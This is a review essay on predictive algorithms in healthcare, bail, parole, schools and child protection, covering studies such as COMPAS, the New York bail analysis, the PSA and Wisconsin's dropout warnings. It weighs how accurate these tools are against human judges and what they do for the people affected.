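The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients just above the cutoff for automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Selecting patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those automatically enrolled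 from 18% to 47%.

A buyer who checked only how accurately the algorithm predicted its target would have approved it. The researchers found the problem because they also had diagnoses, blood pressure readings and test results, so they could measure patients' need separately. A version that predicted a combination of cost and health reduced the bias by 84% in a national set of patient records.

Optum called the findings misleading because doctors were supposed to consider the score alongside other information. Doctors could add patients the algorithm had missed, but the researchers found that this corrected only a small part of the gap. The case is evidence against how Optum and its customers used prediction. It does not support the claim that health needs are unpredictable, since changing the target made the tool much more useful.

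### How representative these cases are

Critics look for failures, so these cases, like the eight tools in *Against Predictive Optimization*, are a poor guide to how often tools fail. Suppose 200 agencies each use a different tool, and critics examine the ten that attract the most complaints and find that eight are bad. Anywhere from 4% to 99% of the 200 tools could be bad, depending on the 190 that nobody examined.

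Access, as well as complaints, determines which tools outsiders check. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam would share the code behind its algorithm. Of 38 police departments, only Plainfield had enough patrol records for a check, and its officers barely used the software. Amsterdam let journalists follow its project closely. An agency that refuses access avoids embarrassment, so the published failures may come partly from the more open agencies, and secretive ones could be doing worse.

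Published evidence can also be biased in the tools' favor. Epic's original accuracy figures, the 29% reported for Chicago's list and the results for TREWS all came from the tools' developers, who, like vendors of hiring software, can choose which results to publish. Neither critics' investigations nor developers' studies provide a random sample of results.

These cases therefore best support conclusions about particular tools and about what an ordinary accuracy test can miss. Measuring how common failures are would take a different kind of study. A government could list every predictive tool its agencies use, draw 30 at random and give outside researchers each tool's scores and the later outcomes. If 15 of the 30 did no better than a simple benchmark, the share of the whole list that did no better would probably be between about a third and two-thirds. That estimate would be imprecise, but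 it would cover obscure tools that nobody has yet had a reason to investigate.

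## Whether algorithms predict better than judges

Most checks of police, welfare and hospital tools compare scores with later outcomes, which doesn't show whether a tool does better than the person who would otherwise decide. Researchers have compared tools with human decision-makers most closely in American courts. Judges there decide millions of times a year whether to jail or release someone, and court records show which of the people they released missed a hearing or were arrested again.

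### COMPAS and the fairness dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool owned by Equivant, formerly called Northpointe. After an arrest, staff ask the defendant 137 questions, such as whether a parent ever went to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, one model scores the risk of any reoffending from 1 to 10 and another scores the risk of violence. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that courts have used COMPAS on more than a million people since 1998, and that its scores inform decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Equivant keeps the formula secret, unlike the points system of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is public.

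In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated white people as low risk almost twice as often as Black people. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest for both groups. Both claims can be true because police re-arrested a larger share of the Black defendants than of the white defendants. ProPublica published its data, which let other researchers examine how accurate COMPAS was.

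### A two-fact formula and untrained people

In a study published in 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College wrote short descriptions of 1,000 of the Broward County defendants, giving each defendant's age, sex, current charge and past offences. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant read 50 descriptions, predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after each prediction whether it was right. Participants earned $1, plus $5 if they were right more than 65% of the time. Twenty people judged each defendant, so Dressel and Farid could also count a majority vote.

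| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Predicting that nobody reoffends | 52% |
| One untrained person, on average | 62% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Majority vote of 20 untrained people | 67% |
| Regression on seven facts | 67% |
| Regression on age and number of past convictions | 67% |

Farid told Route Fifty in *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) that it was "kind of obvious" that young people with many convictions are high-risk. The two-fact regression did not clearly beat COMPAS, since Narayanan's slides give margins of error of one point for COMPAS and two for the regression. The regression also had the advantage of learning from other Broward County defendants, while Equivant sells COMPAS across the country. And the COMPAS risk score uses only part of the 137-item questionnaire. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, by Holsinger, Lowenkamp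 and colleagues, notes that COMPAS collects many facts that can change over time, such as drug use, but that relatively few of them affect the overall score. Still, if a long interview improved the prediction much, COMPAS should have beaten a formula that needs only a date of birth and a criminal record.

The result for untrained people is weaker. Holsinger and colleagues point out that COMPAS beat the average individual by a statistically significant margin. Only the majority vote of 20 people matched it, and courts don't decide bail that way. The critics also argue that the experiment helped participants by showing them only relevant facts and training them with feedback. Most of these critics work in the field they are defending, and Christopher Lowenkamp helped develop the PSA, but they say none of them has ties to COMPAS's owner.

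Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the same data and found that individual participants' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. He takes this as a warning against relying on any one person, but luck could explain most of the range. If someone is right 62% of the time in the long run, their accuracy over 50 cases has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. Among 400 such participants, the worst would typically score a little over 40% and the best a little over 80%.

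Bansak's main finding was that the crowd's risk estimates were poorly calibrated. They were much too extreme, while estimates from a regression and a more complex model were closer to the actual rates. He measured the crowd's estimate as the share of its 20 members who voted yes. But participants could answer only yes or no, so asking them for probabilities would be a fairer test. If all 20 thought a defendant had a 60% chance of reoffending, all 20 would vote yes, and Bansak's method would record their estimate as 100%.

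### When the algorithms pulled ahead

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, ran that test with 645 online participants, who made 32,250 predictions on a 30-point probability scale. They gave feedback to some participants, chosen at random. They used four sets of cases with different base rates, and in two sets they varied how much participants knew about each person.

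The table shows accuracy for the Broward County defendants, counting an estimate above 50% as a prediction of re-arrest.

| | Any re-arrest (base rate 48%) | Violent re-arrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Regression on the same facts | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody is re-arrested | 52% | 89% |

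The first column closely reproduces Dressel and Farid's result. In the second, people without feedback did far worse than COMPAS because they greatly overestimated how much violence there would be, even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate. Feedback corrected most of this. COMPAS's 29-point lead over people without feedback mainly reflects their overestimate. It isn't evidence that COMPAS could pick out violent people, because COMPAS was no more accurate than a rule that flags nobody.

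Ranking is a better test of whether anyone can pick out the riskier people. Lin and colleagues tested ranking with records from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a tool that scores ten areas of a person's life, including employment and substance use. Participants who saw only a person's age, sex and number of past arrests generally ranked people about as well as the statistical models did. Other participants also read a sentence about each of the ten areas. The next table shows how many of the people who reoffended each method placed in its riskier half, when participants had the fuller information but no feedback.

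| | 1,954 people on probation (9% returned to prison or jail) | 311 people under supervision (29% re-arrested) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50% | 50% |
| Untrained people | 58% | 57% |
| LSI-R | 74% | 62% |
| Regression on the same facts | 80% | 66% |

The extra facts hardly improved people's rankings, but they clearly improved the regression's. This fits Dawes's explanation that people know which facts matter but combine them badly.

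People did worse than algorithms because they overestimated rare outcomes unless they received feedback, and because they gained little from a longer list of facts. Judges work under similar conditions. They may never learn what happened to the people they released, violent re-arrest is uncommon, and case files contain far more than five facts. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could record judges' estimates of risk and later tell them the outcomes. This might correct judges who expect too much crime, though improving how they rank defendants by risk could be harder.

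None of the participants was a judge, however. A judge has seen thousands of defendants, which might help even without systematic feedback. But the participants had an easier task in one way, because they read only relevant facts, while real files also contain irrelevant details that could mislead a reader.

### Judges in New York and the missing outcomes

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges' decisions, using records of more than half a million New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the algorithm mainly predicted missed court dates, which the paper calls "crime" in its headline results.

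The researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates from defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records. They could train it only on defendants whom judges had released, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Because of this selective labels problem, there is no outcome to check the model against when it recommends releasing someone a judge jailed.

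The reverse case, in which the algorithm would jail someone a judge released, is easier to check because the records show whether that person missed court. Some New York judges release many more people than others, and the judge a defendant sees depends largely on who is on duty that day. Strict and lenient judges working in the same court at similar times should therefore see similar defendants.

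An invented example shows how the comparison works:

1. A lenient judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 900, of whom 135 miss court.
2. A strict judge sees 1,000 similar defendants and releases 800, of whom 112 miss court.
3. The algorithm takes the 900 people whom the lenient judge released and jails the 100 it rates riskiest. The records show that 40 of those 100 missed court.
4. That leaves 800 people released, of whom 95 missed court, compared with the strict judge's 112.

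The algorithm and the strict judge each jail 200 people, but the algorithm's choices lead to 15% fewer missed court dates. In the real data, the algorithm was also better than stricter judges at selecting additional people to jail. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court.

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated using the algorithm for every decision. They found that the city could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Defenders usually quote these figures, which rest on weaker evidence than the comparison between strict and lenient judges. The simulated algorithm releases many people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to use the outcomes of released people with similar records to estimate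 how the jailed people would have behaved.

### What judges see and what they want

Judges see things that the records leave out. Suppose two defendants have identical records, but one has his mother and his employer in the courtroom and the other tells the judge he does not plan to come back. If the judge jails only the second, a simulation that infers his risk from the released man's outcome would underestimate how many court dates people like him would miss if released. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated their calculations on the assumption that jailed defendants were riskier than their records implied, and still found gains from using the algorithm.

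The comparison between strict and lenient judges avoids most of this problem because it uses only outcomes that happened. But the algorithm starts with people a lenient judge has already screened, so it may benefit from whatever that judge noticed in court. The result supports letting an algorithm choose whom else to jail after a lenient judge has decided, but is weaker evidence for replacing judges altogether. The comparison also assumes that strict judges are no worse than lenient ones at this first screening.

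Judges may also have other aims. A judge who fears that a man will attack his girlfriend might jail him even though he would probably return to court. She might release someone likely to miss a hearing because he would lose his job if jailed. Measured only by missed court dates, both decisions look like mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes and found that their algorithm could reduce both racial disparities in jailing and every category of crime, including violent crime. This partly answers the objection, but court records don't show who lost a job or whose children went into care.

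Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, call predicting missed court dates "enormously difficult for all people", including experienced judges. In separate work, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. He looked for patterns of decisions that a judge's aims and private information could not plausibly explain, which more directly addresses the objection that judges know more or have other aims. The remaining judges may predict well or make mistakes that his method cannot detect.

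### A checklist for bail

The New York model used many facts and a complex method. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a judge could do as well with a checklist. The researchers studied 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large American city between 2010 and 2015. To build the checklist, they fitted a regression on age and previous missed court dates, then rounded its weights to whole numbers.

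| Age | Points | Previous missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or older | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One version of the rule releases anyone with fewer than 10.5 points and sets bail for everyone else. A 40-year-old who has missed court twice has 10 points and is released. A 22-year-old who has missed court once has 12 points and must pay bail.

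Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants missed court. The researchers estimated that the rule would release 84%, with 13.6% missing court, so about half as many people would need to pay bail. A random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, did almost exactly as well with 64 facts as the rule did with two.

The judges' decisions had little to do with this measure of risk, except for defendants who had never missed court. They released about half of the young defendants who had missed court four or more times, and about half of the older defendants who had missed once. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only 50%. The checklist would have treated people with the same age and history alike, removing what Kahneman called noise.

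This study faces the selective labels problem too. The rule would release at least 15% of all defendants against the judge's decision, and the researchers had to estimate how many of them would miss court. If the true rate for that 15% were ten percentage points higher than the estimate, 15.1% of all defendants would miss court instead of 13.6%. The rule would then free many more people but lead to more missed hearings, which a city might still accept. Jung and colleagues tested how much unrecorded information could affect their results and concluded that their findings held up.

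They also tried the same method on 22 public datasets from other fields, and in many cases the simple rules performed comparably to machine learning. They note that Kleinberg and colleagues had not tested simple rules. The New York study is therefore evidence that an algorithm can beat judges, but not that it has to be complex to do so.

### A contest to predict re-arrest in Georgia

The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, ran a forecasting contest in 2021. Entrants received records of more than 18,000 people whom Georgia had released from prison on parole between 2013 and 2015. They estimated the risk of arrest for another 7,807 people in their first, second and third years on parole. The agency scored entries by their average squared error, known as the Brier score.

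*The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) compared the winning entries with very simple predictions. The table gives the errors for men, who made up 88% of the test group. The last row, calculated from the others, compares the winner with predicting the average for every man.

| Average squared error, men | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50% risk for everyone | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
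| The average rate for men | 0.215 | 0.188 | 0.164 |
| Best prediction from age, race and sex | 0.210 | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| Fourth-placed small business | 0.192 | 0.169 | 0.153 |
| First-placed large business | 0.190 | 0.154 | 0.146 |
| *R² of the first-placed large business* | *0.11* | *0.18* | *0.11* |

The simple predictions used only age, race and sex, while the contestants also had people's criminal records. This comparison therefore cannot show that advanced algorithms improved forecasting, although White and colleagues suggest they did. A regression on age and previous arrests might have achieved most of the winners' improvement, but the agency's report on the results does not include that comparison.

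The forecasts for the second and third years also suffer from data leakage. For those years, the agency gave contestants facts about each person's supervision, such as the average number of delinquency reports a year. It had averaged these facts over all three years, so a forecast for the second year could use information from the third. This may have helped the winner reach an R² of 0.18 in the second year. The first-year forecasts did not use these facts, so their R² of 0.11 is the best guide to what a parole office could achieve.

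White, Rief and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*, reviewed 25 reports by winning teams. They found no single best method and no practical difference between the winners' scores, which often differed only in the fifth or sixth decimal place. The claim of no practical difference is too strong for men in the second year, when the first-placed large business had an error 8% lower than the fourth-placed small business, though the gap was only about 1% in the first year. Seven teams added outside data, mostly from the census and in one case on traffic and access to food shops, but reported only small gains.

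*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) also found that many machine learning methods predict reoffending about equally well. Cantrell and colleagues found little benefit from complex models for most of their 484 life outcomes. In the Georgia contest, dozens of teams competed for prizes, but none found a method that did much better than the rest in the first year. The contest doesn't show how close a two-fact formula would have come.

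### The PSA outside its training data

The PSA can also mislead courts about how dangerous defendants are. In its training data, 7% of people with the highest risk score for violence were arrested for a new violent crime after release. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* compared that figure with results from places that had adopted the tool.

| Place | Share of all defendants released | New violent arrest or charge among released people in the high-risk group |
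|---|---|---|
| Cook County, Illinois | 84% | About 1% |
| Kentucky | 69% | 3% |
| New Jersey | 96% | 14% |

The Cook County figures cover October 2017 to December 2018. Only 1% of released people with the PSA's violence flag faced a new violent charge, compared with 0.5% of those without it. If 7% of a high-risk group would have a violent arrest, a court that jailed the whole group would jail about 13 people who would not have one for each person who would. At 1%, it would jail 99. The PSA's score for any new crime also overestimated the risk in Cook County. In the training data, police re-arrested 55% of people with the highest score, but only 24% of people with that score in Cook County faced new charges.

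The tenfold gap in base rates that Wang and colleagues cite appears to come from The Appeal, which reports it only for defendants with the violence flag. The rounded figures of 7% and 1% suggest a ratio closer to seven.

Flaws in the PSA may not explain the whole gap. Cook County counted new charges, while the training figures counted arrests, and not every arrest leads to a charge. Selective labels also matter, because more than half of Cook County's high-risk defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended. If judges kept the most dangerous ones there, the released group would look safer than the high-risk group as a whole. New Jersey released almost everyone, and its rate of violent re-arrest was much higher. A court that relies on the 1% figure to release everyone with a flag could therefore see more violence than it expected, though the figure still gives little support for routinely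 jailing people because of the flag.

Reforms can also make a tool out of date. Koepke and Robinson, in *Danger Ahead*, use the term "zombie predictions" for risk estimates based on data from before a court changed its practices. If a court starts texting reminders, more people will turn up for their hearings, but the old model will keep predicting the old no-show rate.

Arnold Ventures, which built the PSA, replied to The Appeal that the tool's purpose and operation stay the same everywhere, and that courts can consider local circumstances when they set release conditions. That doesn't help a judge who doesn't know the local rates. Matthew DeMichele, lead author of the Kentucky study, suggested regularly adjusting the scores to local outcomes, but said many courts don't collect the data this requires. Kentucky's training materials described flagged defendants as 17 times as likely to commit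 violence. The state's figures put the rate at 3% for flagged defendants and 1% overall, and the court system told The Appeal that the 17-fold figure was a mistake.

### Why both sides cite the same evidence

The critics compare one algorithm with another. COMPAS does no better than a formula that uses two facts, and a random forest that uses 64 facts does no better than a checklist. Defenders compare algorithms with people, as Meehl did, and in New York the algorithm predicted missed court dates better than judges did. Both sides can be right, and Jung and colleagues' paper supports both. Narayanan cites it in his 2019 slides to support his claim that AI is not substantially better than manual scoring, but Jung and colleagues also found that the manual scores did much better than judges.

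This gives courts a better reason to use a public checklist than to buy COMPAS. None of these studies tested COMPAS against judges on the same defendants. Dressel and Farid compared it with regressions and untrained people on defendants in Florida, while the bail studies compared judges with models the researchers had built. COMPAS may well beat judges too, since it roughly matches simple formulas similar to those that beat judges elsewhere, but this inference relies on studies of different places and outcomes.

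Defenders and critics still disagree about how much a better prediction of missed court dates is worth. Defenders can point to the New York simulation, in which the city could jail far fewer people with no more missed hearings. Critics can reply that bail judges elsewhere must also consider violence, which is much rarer, and that even in New Jersey 86% of the released people in the highest-risk group had no new violent arrest. Trials in working courts can also show how judges respond to a score they are free to ignore, which these comparisons leave out.

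## Whether acting on predictions improves people's lives

An accurate prediction helps people only if it leads to an action that works. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a predictive tool as a change of policy and want to judge it by what happens to people after an agency adopts it. They want agencies to count all the money, staff and data a tool requires, and to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Their working paper has 35 authors, including Narayanan, Kapoor, Salganik, Recht and Kosuke Imai, a statistician who has helped study the PSA in a randomised trial.

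Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report that injuries to children fell by 29% in a trial of a tool for child protection workers. Despite this much more favourable result, they too conclude that researchers should evaluate algorithms by the decisions that result, not by their predictions alone.

### What better prediction is worth to a school

Suppose 100 of a school district's 1,000 pupils will drop out if nobody helps them. The district can tutor 100 pupils, and tutoring prevents 20% of the dropouts that would otherwise occur among them.

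| What the district does | Future dropouts reached | Dropouts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Fills 100 places at random | 10 | 2 |
| Fills 100 places using a tool with 35% precision | 35 | 7 |
| Adds another 100 places, filled at 20% precision | 55 | 11 |
| Keeps 100 places and the tool, but makes the programme twice as effective | 35 | 14 |
| Keeps 100 places and the original programme, but predicts perfectly | 100 | 20 |

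The tool's precision is lower for the second 100 places because it has already picked the pupils it rates riskiest, but those places still prevent four more dropouts. To prevent as many dropouts in total with the original 100 places, the district would need to raise the tool's precision from 35% to 55%. To match the better programme, it would need to raise precision to 70%. If tutoring doesn't work, the district prevents no dropouts, however accurate the tool is.

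Few schools would choose pupils at random. If counsellors chose pupils using their own judgement, and 30% of those pupils would otherwise drop out, they would prevent six dropouts, and the tool would prevent only one more.

### When to pay for accuracy

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, works out a general rule for this kind of choice. He defines the prediction-access ratio as the gain from helping slightly more people divided by the gain from predicting slightly better. If the benefits of a programme follow a bell curve and a linear regression predicts them, the ratio is:

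prediction-access ratio = √R² ÷ α

Here R² measures how well the predictions capture how much each person would benefit, and α is the share of people the programme can serve. With an R² of 0.04 and places for 5% of people, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4, so the agency should add places unless doing so costs more than four times as much as an equivalent improvement in prediction. For yes/no outcomes the ratio is usually higher.

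Perdomo limits the result to programmes that help most of the people they reach, such as vaccination or tutoring, so it is not a reason to jail more defendants. The result also assumes that the agency knows its costs and can predict how much each person would benefit, which is harder than predicting who is at risk.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) considers an agency that wants to find the people in greatest need but can assess only some people in person. The table applies the paper's formula, which assumes bell curves, to an agency looking for the worst-off fifth of a population.

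| Share of people assessed | R² of the predictions | Share of the worst-off fifth found |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 29% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 44% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 54% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 69% |

A very weak model with an R² of 0.05 finds nearly 50% more of the people it is looking for than random choice does. This supports the defenders' view that poor predictions can still be useful. But an agency whose model already has an R² of 0.25 raises the share it finds by 25 percentage points if it doubles the number of people it assesses, compared with 11 points if it raises R² to 0.45. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because improvements matter most when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. They found a similar pattern in the records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Their measure ignores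 people flagged by mistake, so it suits offers of help but not investigations or punishments.

Agencies can also improve predictions by waiting for more information, but people may come to harm in the meantime. Suppose 100 pupils each have a 30% chance of leaving school every year for four years, and a place on a programme guarantees that a pupil stays. Helping all 100 at the start would prevent 76 dropouts. After two years only 49 would still be at school, and helping them all would prevent 25. Using a tool at the start that found only half the pupils would prevent 38 dropouts, more than using a perfect tool two years later.

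*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows that the ranking of the remaining people can get worse over time even as the prediction for each person improves. The people at highest risk are the easiest to identify, and they tend to leave first. Those who remain are more alike and harder to rank. Waiting is therefore a worse choice when risks differ widely between people or when the agency has money to help many of them.

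### Predictions that change what they predict

Schools predict who will drop out so that they can prevent it. In the example above, 35 of the 100 pupils the tool chose would have dropped out. Tutoring keeps seven of them at school, so 28 drop out and the tool's measured precision falls from 35% to 28%. Someone who checked its accuracy afterwards might conclude that the tool was getting worse, even though its precision fell because the tutoring worked.

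Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, call such predictions self-defeating. A school wants its predictions of high risk to be self-defeating, but a self-defeating prediction of low risk can be dangerous. Their example is a pneumonia model that rates patients with asthma as low-risk, like the hospital model in *Against Predictive Optimization*. Doctors who trusted it would send these patients home without the care they need.

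Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Zezulka and Genin imagine an employment office that predicts who will be out of work for a long time. Some officials want to give the best training courses to people at moderate risk, because they think those at the highest risk will fail anyway. If the office adopts that policy, the highest-risk people get less help, more of them stay unemployed, and the predictions look accurate. This mistake is harder to notice than the one in the hospital, where unexpected deaths would alert the doctors.

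Zezulka and Genin found in Swiss records that high-risk jobseekers had been less likely to get the most effective courses, although they tended to benefit most from them. Officials who favour efficiency and those who want to put the neediest first could therefore support the same policy, though they could not have learned this from a risk score alone.

They propose predicting two outcomes for each person, one with the programme and one without it. Suppose one jobseeker has an 80% risk of long-term unemployment without training and 75% with it, and another has a 50% risk without it and 30% with it. A risk score would give the first jobseeker priority, but training would reduce the second's risk by four times as much. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers have to compare similar people who did and did not get training, preferably where a lottery decided who got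 it.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

By 2015 more than half of American public schools had an early warning system for dropouts. Wisconsin's system, launched in 2012, uses more than 40 facts about each pupil, such as test scores, family income and school size, to estimate whether pupils aged about 10 to 14 will finish high school on time. The state recommends that schools help the roughly 11% of pupils labelled high-risk first, but lets each school choose what help to give.

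*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. The AUC was 0.80, well above the PSA's 0.678 in New Mexico. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. The system's precision was therefore slightly above 30%, close to the invented tool's 35%, although some pupils who miss their graduation date finish later.

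The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the label helped pupils. The system labels a pupil high-risk if the upper end of their estimated chance of graduating is below 78.5%. Pupils at 78.4% and 78.6% are almost identical, but only those at 78.4% get the label. If the label brings useful help, graduation rates should be slightly higher just below the cutoff than just above it.

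Among 1,888 pupils close to the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from minus 2.0 to 11.6 points, so the effect could be zero or more than one extra graduate for every ten pupils labelled. Labelling pupils as moderate rather than low risk had an estimated effect of 2.2 points, which was also uncertain. Both estimates apply only to pupils near a cutoff, and pupils at much higher risk might benefit more or less.

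The scores also put some pupils in the wrong order. Among pupils who really had an 80% chance of graduating on time, white pupils had a score of about 0.35 and non-white pupils about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would help the white pupils first, although one aim of the system was to reduce racial gaps.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. Its schools are so segregated that, within a school, information about individual pupils does little to improve predictions of who will graduate. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers calculated that choosing pupils by the characteristics of their school and district would prevent at least as many dropouts as using individual scores, and cost less. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

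That calculation assumes that help works equally well for every pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying it to places such as New York City, whose social and geographic make-up may be very different. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a more general result by Shirali and others, that choosing individuals is better than choosing whole groups, such as schools, only when inequality between the groups is low, which it is not in Wisconsin, and the budget is high.

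In one earlier trial of warning systems, the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools, with roughly 38,000 pupils in total, to adopt a system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of pupils with low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) adds that fewer pupils failed courses. A year is too short to show whether more pupils graduate, and the schools found the systems difficult to introduce.

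### Bail decisions in Kentucky and Dane County

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from the state. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly, and that the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also increased. Her comparison over time cannot fully separate the effect of the scores from other changes in Kentucky's courts, but it clearly shows that judges did not consistently follow the recommendations.

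Simulations such as the New York bail study assume that the court follows the algorithm. Kentucky's experience suggests that a court whose judges can ignore the scores would achieve only a fraction of the simulated gains.

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The commissioner, the court official who sets bail, saw the PSA scores and a recommendation in half of the hearings and neither in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived and that nobody else knew the numbers in advance, so prosecutors could not influence which cases came with a score.

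*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. The table shows their decisions for defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime.

| Decision | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release without payment | 45% | 58% |
| Bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
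| Higher bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes had no measurable effect on defendants' behaviour. In cases with the PSA, 28% of defendants committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in cases without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations, though they are certain of neither. The PSA may not have ranked defendants well in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. Bail itself may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave well if they had to pay bail but not if the court released them without payment, and that everyone else would behave the same either way.

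If the second explanation is right, even a perfectly accurate score could have achieved little. The PSA changed whether a defendant had to pay in 13% of cases with a score of 5. If only 5% of those defendants responded to bail, about 0.65% of cases with that score would have ended differently. A trial would need about 73,000 cases in each group to detect a difference that small reliably. This is more a finding about bail than about prediction, and it suggests the county should first find out whether requiring payment does any good.

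Dane County provided the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, according to a county memo (Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The researchers did not present their final results until four years later. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as something commissioners may use.

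### Tools that help decide which families to investigate

American child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year and cannot visit every family. Social workers often have a few minutes to decide which reports to investigate. Grimon and Mills calculate from California records that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. The existing system therefore misses many children, but investigations frighten families, and in extreme cases the agency takes a child away.

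The best-known attempt to improve these decisions is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which gives call screeners a score but leaves the decision to them. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) includes evaluations of how staff used the tool and its effects. Grimon and Mills report that two studies with designs similar to a before-and-after comparison found smaller racial disparities in the agency's interventions when workers had the scores, but less clear effects on children's welfare.

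Neither a narrower racial gap nor an accurate prediction of foster placement shows that children are safer. The agency recommends whether a child goes into foster care, so a high score could make staff more suspicious and help cause the placement it predicts. Hospital records are a better check because doctors treat injuries whatever the score was. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, who had helped to develop the Allegheny scores, tested them against such records in *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*.

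The most discouraging evidence comes from Britain, where in 2020 the research organisation What Works for Children's Social Care built models from the records of four local authorities to predict outcomes such as whether a child's case would become more serious. None of the models reached the standard of accuracy the organisation had set in advance. On average, they missed about four in five of the children at risk, and about six in ten of the children they flagged were not at risk.

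A precision of about 40% might be enough for offering tutoring, but in child protection a wrong flag may lead to an investigation, and social workers who trusted low scores would miss many children in danger. The British researchers tested only predictions from old records and did not give the scores to social workers, so the study cannot show whether social workers would do better with a weak score than without one.

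### The trial in which injuries fell

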